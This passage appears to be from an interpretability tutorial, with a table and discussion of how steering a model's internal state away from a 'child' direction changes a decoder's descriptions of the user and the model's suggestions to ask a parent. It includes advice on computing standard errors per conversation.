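| Change to the state | Descriptions of a child | Replies that suggest asking a parent |
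|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Away from "child" | 35% | 15% |
| Random directions, on average | 67% | 38% |
| Away from "student" | 60% | 35% |

Steering away from "child" lowers the rate of descriptions by 35 points, compared with 10 for "student" and 3 for random directions. The replies also change most for "child" and least for random directions. This supports both parts of the claim, although the remaining 35% could reflect the decoder's default tendencies or a representation that the vector only partly removed. Testing conversations with users known to be adults would help distinguish these explanations.

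The auditor should base the uncertainty estimate on the number of conversations, not the number of descriptions. If the drop has a standard deviation of 30 points across the 40 conversations, the standard error of the average drop is 30/√40, or about 4.7 points. Treating all 800 descriptions as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is.

If instead the descriptions changed but the replies did not, the decoder would be responding to something the target does not use for this decision. If the replies changed while 70% of the descriptions still mentioned a child, the claim would probably be coming from the text or from the decoder's prior about people who ask for help with homework.
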